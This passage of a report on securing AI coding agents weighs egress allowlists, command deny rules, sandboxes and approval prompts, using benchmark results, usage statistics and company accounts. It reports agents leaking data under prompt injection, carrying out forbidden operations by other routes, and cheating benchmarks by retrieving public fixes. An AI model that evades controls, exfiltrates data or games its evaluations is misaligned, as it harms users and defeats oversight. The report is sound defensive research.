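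None of these results applies directly to an agent with an unrestricted shell. In all their Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues switched off a tool that ran arbitrary Python code. They did this, and required limits on terminal commands, because no rule about arguments can establish what an arbitrary program will do. FORGE doesn't detect traffic that bypasses the tools and network libraries it monitors, but an egress control outside the agent's environment would still apply to that traffic.

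### Harmful text and harm in a sandbox

Some safety tests count an attack as successful when the model agrees to it in writing. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such agreement predicts harmful action. Five models were given 600 attack scenarios under four system prompts, ranging from no safety instructions to very long ones, for 12,000 cases in total. In one run, the model could only write a reply, and another model judged whether the reply went along with the attack. In a separate run of each case, the model had working tools in a sandbox, and a program checked for harmful changes to files, messages, databases or other stored data.

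| | Harm in the sandbox | No harm in the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text went along with the attack | 56 | 1,778 |
| Text passed the check | 291 | 9,875 |

Whether a written answer passed the text check barely helped predict whether the case would cause harm in the sandbox. Harm occurred in 2.9% of the cases that passed and 3.1% of those that failed. Of the 347 cases with harm, 291 (84%) had passed the text check, but about 85% of all cases passed it, so a check with no predictive value would have produced nearly the same figure.

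The two runs used different prompts and gave the model different tools, and a model may also behave differently when it tries the same task twice. Tian and colleagues therefore warn against treating the 291 cases as mistakes by the judge. The result still matters for measuring controls, because a deny rule or an egress control acts on what the agent does. A company that tests only what its agent writes could easily misjudge how often those controls will have to block an action.

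Safety instructions also reduced harmful replies more than harmful actions. The most effective version cut the share of replies that went along with an attack from 28% to 9%. Sandbox harm fell from 4.1% with no safety instructions to about 2.4% at best. Tian and colleagues deliberately left out network restrictions and file permissions, so their results show the harm such controls would still have to stop but don't test whether they would stop it.

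### Has anyone tested both controls together?

No published experiment appears to have tested an egress control and a deny rule both separately and together on the same set of attempts, though several come close.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, switched the security settings of six coding harnesses on and off, using the same model throughout. Network isolation cut successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. Lists of forbidden commands also reduced successful attacks, and the agent completed slightly more tasks. The headline results compare each kind of setting on and off, so they don't show the combined effect of network isolation and command lists. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents could sometimes carry out a forbidden operation another way.

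*Silent Egress* (2026) compared a domain allowlist with safety instructions in the prompt. The agent tried to send data out in all 30 runs, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. With two kinds of prompt defense combined, 57% of the runs still leaked data. The attacker's domain was clearly outside the allowlist, so it was easy to block. An attack through an approved service, like the one on Cowork, would have been a harder test.

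*Names Are Not Objects* used a more useful method, starting with all the defenses on and then removing them. Removing the approval step for sensitive requests let 18 more attacks succeed, and removing the policy rules inside the command sandbox let 7 more succeed. When two defenses overlapped, removing only one could make it look useless because the other still worked, so the researchers also removed both together. The overlapping pair they describe protected file access. The same method would work for an egress control and a deny rule.

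FORGE's AgentDojo results include a full comparison of two different safeguards. AgentDojo has a simple defense that repeats the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results. Palumbo and colleagues ran the agent with and without this reminder, and with and without FORGE's less strict policy:

| Successful attacks | No reminder | Reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No policy | 25.2% | 14.1% |
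| FORGE policy | 1.7% | 0.9% |

The reminder alone let through 56% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If it had worked equally well on the attacks that got past FORGE, about 0.95% would have succeeded with both, close to the 0.9% observed. The reminder changes what the model attempts and FORGE checks what it does, so it makes sense that they fail in different ways. The reminder was less effective when combined with AgentDojo's tool filter. The filter alone let 4.2% of attacks succeed, so the same calculation predicts 2.4% with both, but 3.1% succeeded.

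Checks that work alike seem to fail together more often. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found correlated errors among language models that judged agents' actions, even when the models came from different companies. It also cites an earlier test of seven defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Every pair the researchers could measure had positively correlated failures, but most of those associations disappeared once they accounted for each attack's difficulty, because some attacks were hard for every defense. A company that wants a second check to catch different mistakes should therefore not just add another model to read the same commands.

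Singh and Srinivasa's experiment is closest to the missing one. They ran a coding agent with no added controls, with a guard that checks tool calls, with a sandbox with no network connection, and with both the guard and the sandbox. The sandbox alone prevented all the harm they measured, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second. In every failed run, the task included uploading a report.

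In the combined setup, an intermediary outside the sandbox sent any request that the guard approved. This restored the uploads, but because the guard checked only the destination, it also allowed the leak described earlier, which the sandbox alone had prevented. In the invented example, adding a second control could only reduce the number of successful attempts. That holds when either control can block an action on its own, but not when one can make exceptions to the other.

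Singh and Srinivasa then added a check on each request's content. All the ordinary tasks succeeded again, but two attacks in the larger set still leaked a secret. In a further test, a rule that fixed exactly what the report could contain stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. A more flexible version blocked both attacks and accepted both harmless reports, which is encouraging, but four cases are very little evidence.

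The experiments don't isolate the effect of the network, because the sandboxed setups also made protected files read-only and refused some calls before they ran. All the main runs used the same model, and many repeated the same tasks.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 categories and put only one paper under network egress control. None of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control compared its own mechanism with one from the other group on a shared benchmark. As a result, readers can't tell whether the two approaches replace or reinforce each other.

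The count of one may be too low. Rashidi's listed search terms include "sandbox", "access control" and "Model Context Protocol", but not "egress", "firewall" or "exfiltration". The survey also gives each paper a single category, so work that treats egress as part of a sandbox would appear under isolation.

Rashidi reports stronger evidence that deny rules are weak. An automated tool called ShellSieve used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, then tested those workarounds in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of workaround. Like the penetration tests, this was a deliberate search for gaps, so the figures are weak evidence about honest mistakes.

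A direct test would give the same agent the same harmful tasks in four setups: neither control, egress control alone, deny rules alone, and both. It would need to measure disclosure and destruction separately, and include harmless tasks to show how much the controls interfere with legitimate work. It would also need far more runs than most of these studies had. With the miss rates in the invented example, 42 of 400 destructive attempts would get past both controls if they failed independently, and 60 if the egress control blocked nothing that the deny rules missed. Telling these cases apart reliably would take at least 400 destructive attempts with both controls on, and more to measure each control alone.

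## What the restrictions cost in tests and daily use

Restrictions that block harmful actions also block some useful ones. An agent may fail a task it could otherwise have finished, or spend more money finding another way to do it. People who work with the agent are interrupted more often, and some respond by loosening or disabling the restrictions.

### Twelve coding agents under enterprise limits

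Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the cost for 12 coding agents, each a model paired with a harness. The agents worked on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software and setting up servers. Each agent tried every task three times at each of three levels:

1. **No limits:** administrator rights, open internet access and writable files.
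2. **Ordinary user:** no administrator rights, but the same network and file access.
3. **All limits:** an ordinary user with even fewer privileges, read-only system folders and a default-deny proxy.

The proxy permitted 205 domains, a list the researchers adapted from the default for the web version of Claude Code. They added no domains for particular tasks, although the standard solutions to 36 tasks needed downloads from 30 domains in total, 21 of which were not on the list.

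| Agent | Success, no limits | Success, ordinary user | Success, all limits | Extra cost with all limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
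| Average of all 12 agents | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | 41% |

Removing administrator rights lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points on average, and the remaining limits together lowered it by only about 2 more. Because each level adds to the restrictions of the one before, the test can't isolate the proxy's effect. Some tasks that already failed at the second level might also have failed behind the proxy alone, so 2 points may understate its effect. But for a company whose agents already run as ordinary users, 2 points is the more relevant figure.

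Agents rarely stopped early when a limit blocked them. They kept working until time ran out, or finished with a wrong solution. Successful runs also became more expensive. In 100 runs of one compilation task, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded about as often with the limits as without them, but the median cost nearly tripled. In that task and another that the researchers examined closely, nearly all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building a missing program from source.

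With all the limits on, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records (33%) included at least one blocked attempt. The proxy blocked something in 500 runs, the privilege limits did in 283, and the read-only folders did in 158. Nobody had told the agents about the policy, so a blocked download doesn't mean an agent was defying a rule. Runs with proxy refusals averaged 10.5 of them, but some were probably automatic retries by package installers.

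Part of the measured loss does not reflect the agents' ability. Seven tasks were impossible under the policy, six because they required writing to a read-only folder and one because it needed a file from a site that wasn't on the allowlist. In another task, every run initially failed because the grading program looked for the finished software only where an administrator would have installed it. After the researchers corrected the grader, 80.6% of those runs passed. The limits lowered scores by 7.1 to 18.3 points, depending on the agent, or by 2.4 to 13.5 points when the seven impossible tasks are excluded.

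The study measured how much the limits hindered agents, but not how much protection they gave. Its allowlist includes GitHub and all of Amazon's cloud addresses, where almost anyone can open an account and receive files, so it would not prevent the kind of leak that affected Cowork. A list strict enough to prevent such leaks might hinder agents more, though it need not if the company supplies what they need in advance. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), agents repaired software in an environment that could reach only the model provider, and Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of 642 tasks.

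### When a lower score isn't lost ability

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs whose official fixes are public. If an agent has been looking up these fixes, blocking network access will lower its score without making it worse at programming. The Avalon-M1 researchers found this kind of cheating in their own training tasks, and others have since measured how much it inflates scores.

For the Cursor research post *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reran the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with two changes. Agents could no longer see the project's version history, which sometimes contained the fix, and a proxy limited their network access to package registries. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A model reviewed 731 of the original Opus 4.8 runs and classified 63% of the successful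 ones as having retrieved the fix.

Opus 4.8 lost only about 16% of its successes under the restrictions, so it could apparently have solved most of those bugs without looking them up. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, which suggests they barely hindered honest work on these tasks, although a newer model might also make more legitimate use of the web.

Training can teach a model to look up the answer. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in sandboxes that still contained the project's later history. The share of attempts in which the model searched that history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 training steps, because finding the answer earned a reward. In a separate test of a larger model, the pass rate was 65% with the network and history open and 50% with both closed. Of the 39 successful runs in the open setting,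 19 had used one of these shortcuts. The test had only 60 runs, so some of the 15-point gap could be due to chance.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) changed only the history, removing later changes from 300 tasks. None of the eight models scored higher as a result, and the largest drop was 8.0 points. This comparison is cleaner than Jain's because an agent fixing a bug has no legitimate use for changes that developers made afterwards.

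Closing the network can also make a correct solution fail its tests. Liu and colleagues dropped nine tasks from another benchmark because the tests that grade them need the internet and would time out no matter what the agent submitted.

Lost shortcuts probably explain little of the drop that Davidovich and colleagues measured, since GitHub stayed on their allowlist and most of the drop came before the proxy was turned on. Still, a company whose agents do worse after a restriction should read some of the failed runs before relaxing it, to see whether the agents lost a package they needed or a shortcut they shouldn't have been using.

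### How friction wears a control away

Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before running each command that could change something. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. The test with paid testers is better evidence of fatigue, because they refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

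Fatigue also leads people to loosen their settings. After approving ten harmless Python scripts, a user might add a rule that allows every Python command. The rule stays after the task ends, and it also allows scripts that delete or upload files. A deny rule for `terraform destroy` doesn't block a Python script that does the same thing, and under the new rule that script runs without a prompt.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for the shell, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users whose rules let the agent run almost any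 code could be nearly half or about a quarter. Permission checks were switched off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. That can work when an agent drifts slowly off course, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was gone nine seconds after a single request.

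One way to slow this erosion is to reduce approval prompts. When Anthropic added Claude Code's sandbox, prompts fell by 84%, because most commands inside it no longer needed approval. An enforced boundary can therefore make an agent more convenient to use, though isolation has drawbacks, such as hiding the agent from endpoint security software. Auto mode also counters some of the erosion by ignoring allow rules broad enough to run any code, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

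*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes how three companies handle the remaining friction. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, deny all recursive deletes (commands that remove a folder and everything in it) and let auto mode judge other commands. Garner Health used to maintain lists of approved commands by hand, which its platform engineering manager found tedious. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto still checks every call by hand when working on production infrastructure.

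At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included an auto-mode denial, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down. False alarms alone could produce the same figure. In Anthropic's own test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, if each session had 26 harmless calls, about 10% of sessions would include a false alarm. Gusto would have to check what the classifier blocked to know which explanation is right.

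### Why the flagged sessions don't show cause

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, severe unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This seems to show that less friction also meant less harm. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity it tested. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

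Users chose their own mode, which could explain the gap, but the flagging alone could also have produced it. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contained severe unrequested harm. The safety systems flag all of the harmful sessions and some harmless ones, for a total of 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions. Harm then appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions, although the two modes were equally safe. The systems might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if, for instance, blocked attempts trigger flags.

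Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions in each mode or the share that its systems flagged, so readers can't rule this out. It probably has the data for a better comparison. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on some plans on August 14, 2026, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. If severe harm per 1,000 sessions decreased for the plans that switched but not for the others, that would be much stronger evidence, because the date of the switch didn't depend on how risky anyone's work was.

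### Separate egress lists for a healthcare fleet

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where a leak of patient records could break US privacy law. Each agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in its own virtual machine.

On March 11, 2026, another agent audited the fleet and found four serious problems on three machines. One machine had 12 credentials in a file that its shell loads at startup, and a second had an Amazon key in the same kind of file. On two machines, any process could read the file that held all of the agent's credentials. The audit agent fixed all four problems the same day, but some less serious ones remained unfixed. The other six machines had at most minor problems.

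The audit agent needed access to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable target in the fleet. Maiti limited the agent's permissions and recorded its actions in logs it couldn't change, but acknowledges that a scanner that isn't an agent might be safer.

The company planned a separate egress allowlist for each role:

| Role | Permitted destinations |
| --- | --- |
| Research and development | The model provider, GitHub and Linear, a project tracker |
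| Operations | The model provider, Slack and Telegram |
| Security audit | The model provider, the fleet's own machines and Google's metadata service |

Separate lists limit which services each agent can reach. For example, the research agents can't post to Telegram, while the operations agents can't reach GitHub. But the operations list still includes two messaging services that an agent could use to send data to outsiders, and the audit agent can reach a metadata service, which may provide cloud credentials. These entries need the same scrutiny as the address that let files out of Cowork.

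Maiti expects difficulties in running the lists because the network rules work on IP addresses, which large services change often, and because developers need temporary access to new destinations. Maiti doesn't specify who should approve these exceptions or when they should end. Without an end date, a temporary exception can easily become permanent, much like the allow rules in Claude Code.

The paper's summary describes a deployed architecture and 90 days of results. But according to its account of the hardening, the first machines allowed all outbound traffic. The March version filtered domain lookups and logged outbound connections, and the allowlists were part of a system the company was still migrating to. The first version dates from February 3 and the paper from March, so they are fewer than 90 days apart. The paper is therefore useful for showing what companies find when they look,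 but it does not measure what per-role lists block or how much work they interrupt.

### How many organizations use these controls

Surveys give only a rough idea of how widely organizations use these controls, and the four cited here all have ties to companies that sell security products. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes, comes closest to measuring enforcement. In that survey, 23% of organizations said they enforce AI security at the point of action, 31% said they rely mainly on written policies and employee compliance, and 11% said they have nothing in place. The 23% could include organizations that use egress proxies, tool-call checks or other filters, so it isn't an adoption rate for either control. The report also found that 91% learn what an agent did only after it has acted.

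In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, about 46% of security chiefs believed they could control what their agents interact with, and 45% believed they could authorize individual tool calls. Okta sells identity software, and the security chiefs who expressed confidence may not have tested the controls.

The other two surveys give sample sizes but address the question less directly. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls report finds* covers a survey by Check Point, a firewall maker, of 1,042 security and IT professionals. It found that 64% of organizations had agents in pilot or production, but only 26% called their architecture ready or nearly ready for AI workloads. Cloud Security Alliance's *Survey Reveals 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* is based on 418 responses from January 2026. Token, a security vendor, paid for the survey and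 helped write the questions. If the 82% figure is roughly right, many companies have agents that no allowlist covers because nobody knew one was needed.

UpGuard (2026), another security vendor, avoided the problem of self-reporting by examining 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories. Only 1.1% contained any deny rule, while 22.2% allowed the standard deletion command with any arguments and 21.3% allowed a common tool for sending web requests. Each file holds one developer's settings for one project, so a company's managed deny rules would not appear in it. Developers who publish these files by accident may also be less careful than most. The count is good evidence that individuals rarely write deny rules, which makes it more important for administrators to do so.

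Many developers write their restrictions as instructions to the model rather than as enforced controls. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and identified 870 security rules. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had an equivalent among Claude Code's built-in controls, depending on how closely a control had to match. A built-in rule can block a particular command, but none can enforce "Never commit secrets" because none checks the contents of a commit. Some teams may enforce such rules elsewhere, but developers can't tell from the file which rules are only advice.

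### Introducing restrictions that people will keep

Before enforcing an allowlist, a company can run ordinary jobs with the proxy in audit mode, which only logs violations. It can also replay old jobs. Davidovich and colleagues ran each benchmark task's standard solution under the full limits. On the 50 tasks where the standard solution still worked, agents' success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could use the same method to find the jobs that need a new permission or a local copy of some software. The logging period should have an end date, and any deny rule that protects a production database should be in force from the start.

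Changes to the lists should get the same review as changes to code. One line that allows every Python command, or a whole messaging service, can give an agent more power than a large change to its program. A second person should approve the line, and the record should include who asked for it, why, and when it expires. Maiti found that security settings had drifted apart from one machine to the next, and keeping one reviewed copy for the whole fleet also helps with that.

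People also need to know which rule stopped them and who can change it. Otherwise they can't tell a deliberate restriction from a fault, and switching off the checks may look like the quickest fix. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that when auto mode stopped a session, "it made sense and explained why." The proxy in *Permission Denied* returned only an error code, and agents spent much of their extra effort looking for substitutes. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test a more helpful message, but one that pointed to an approved source for the same package might have saved some of that effort.
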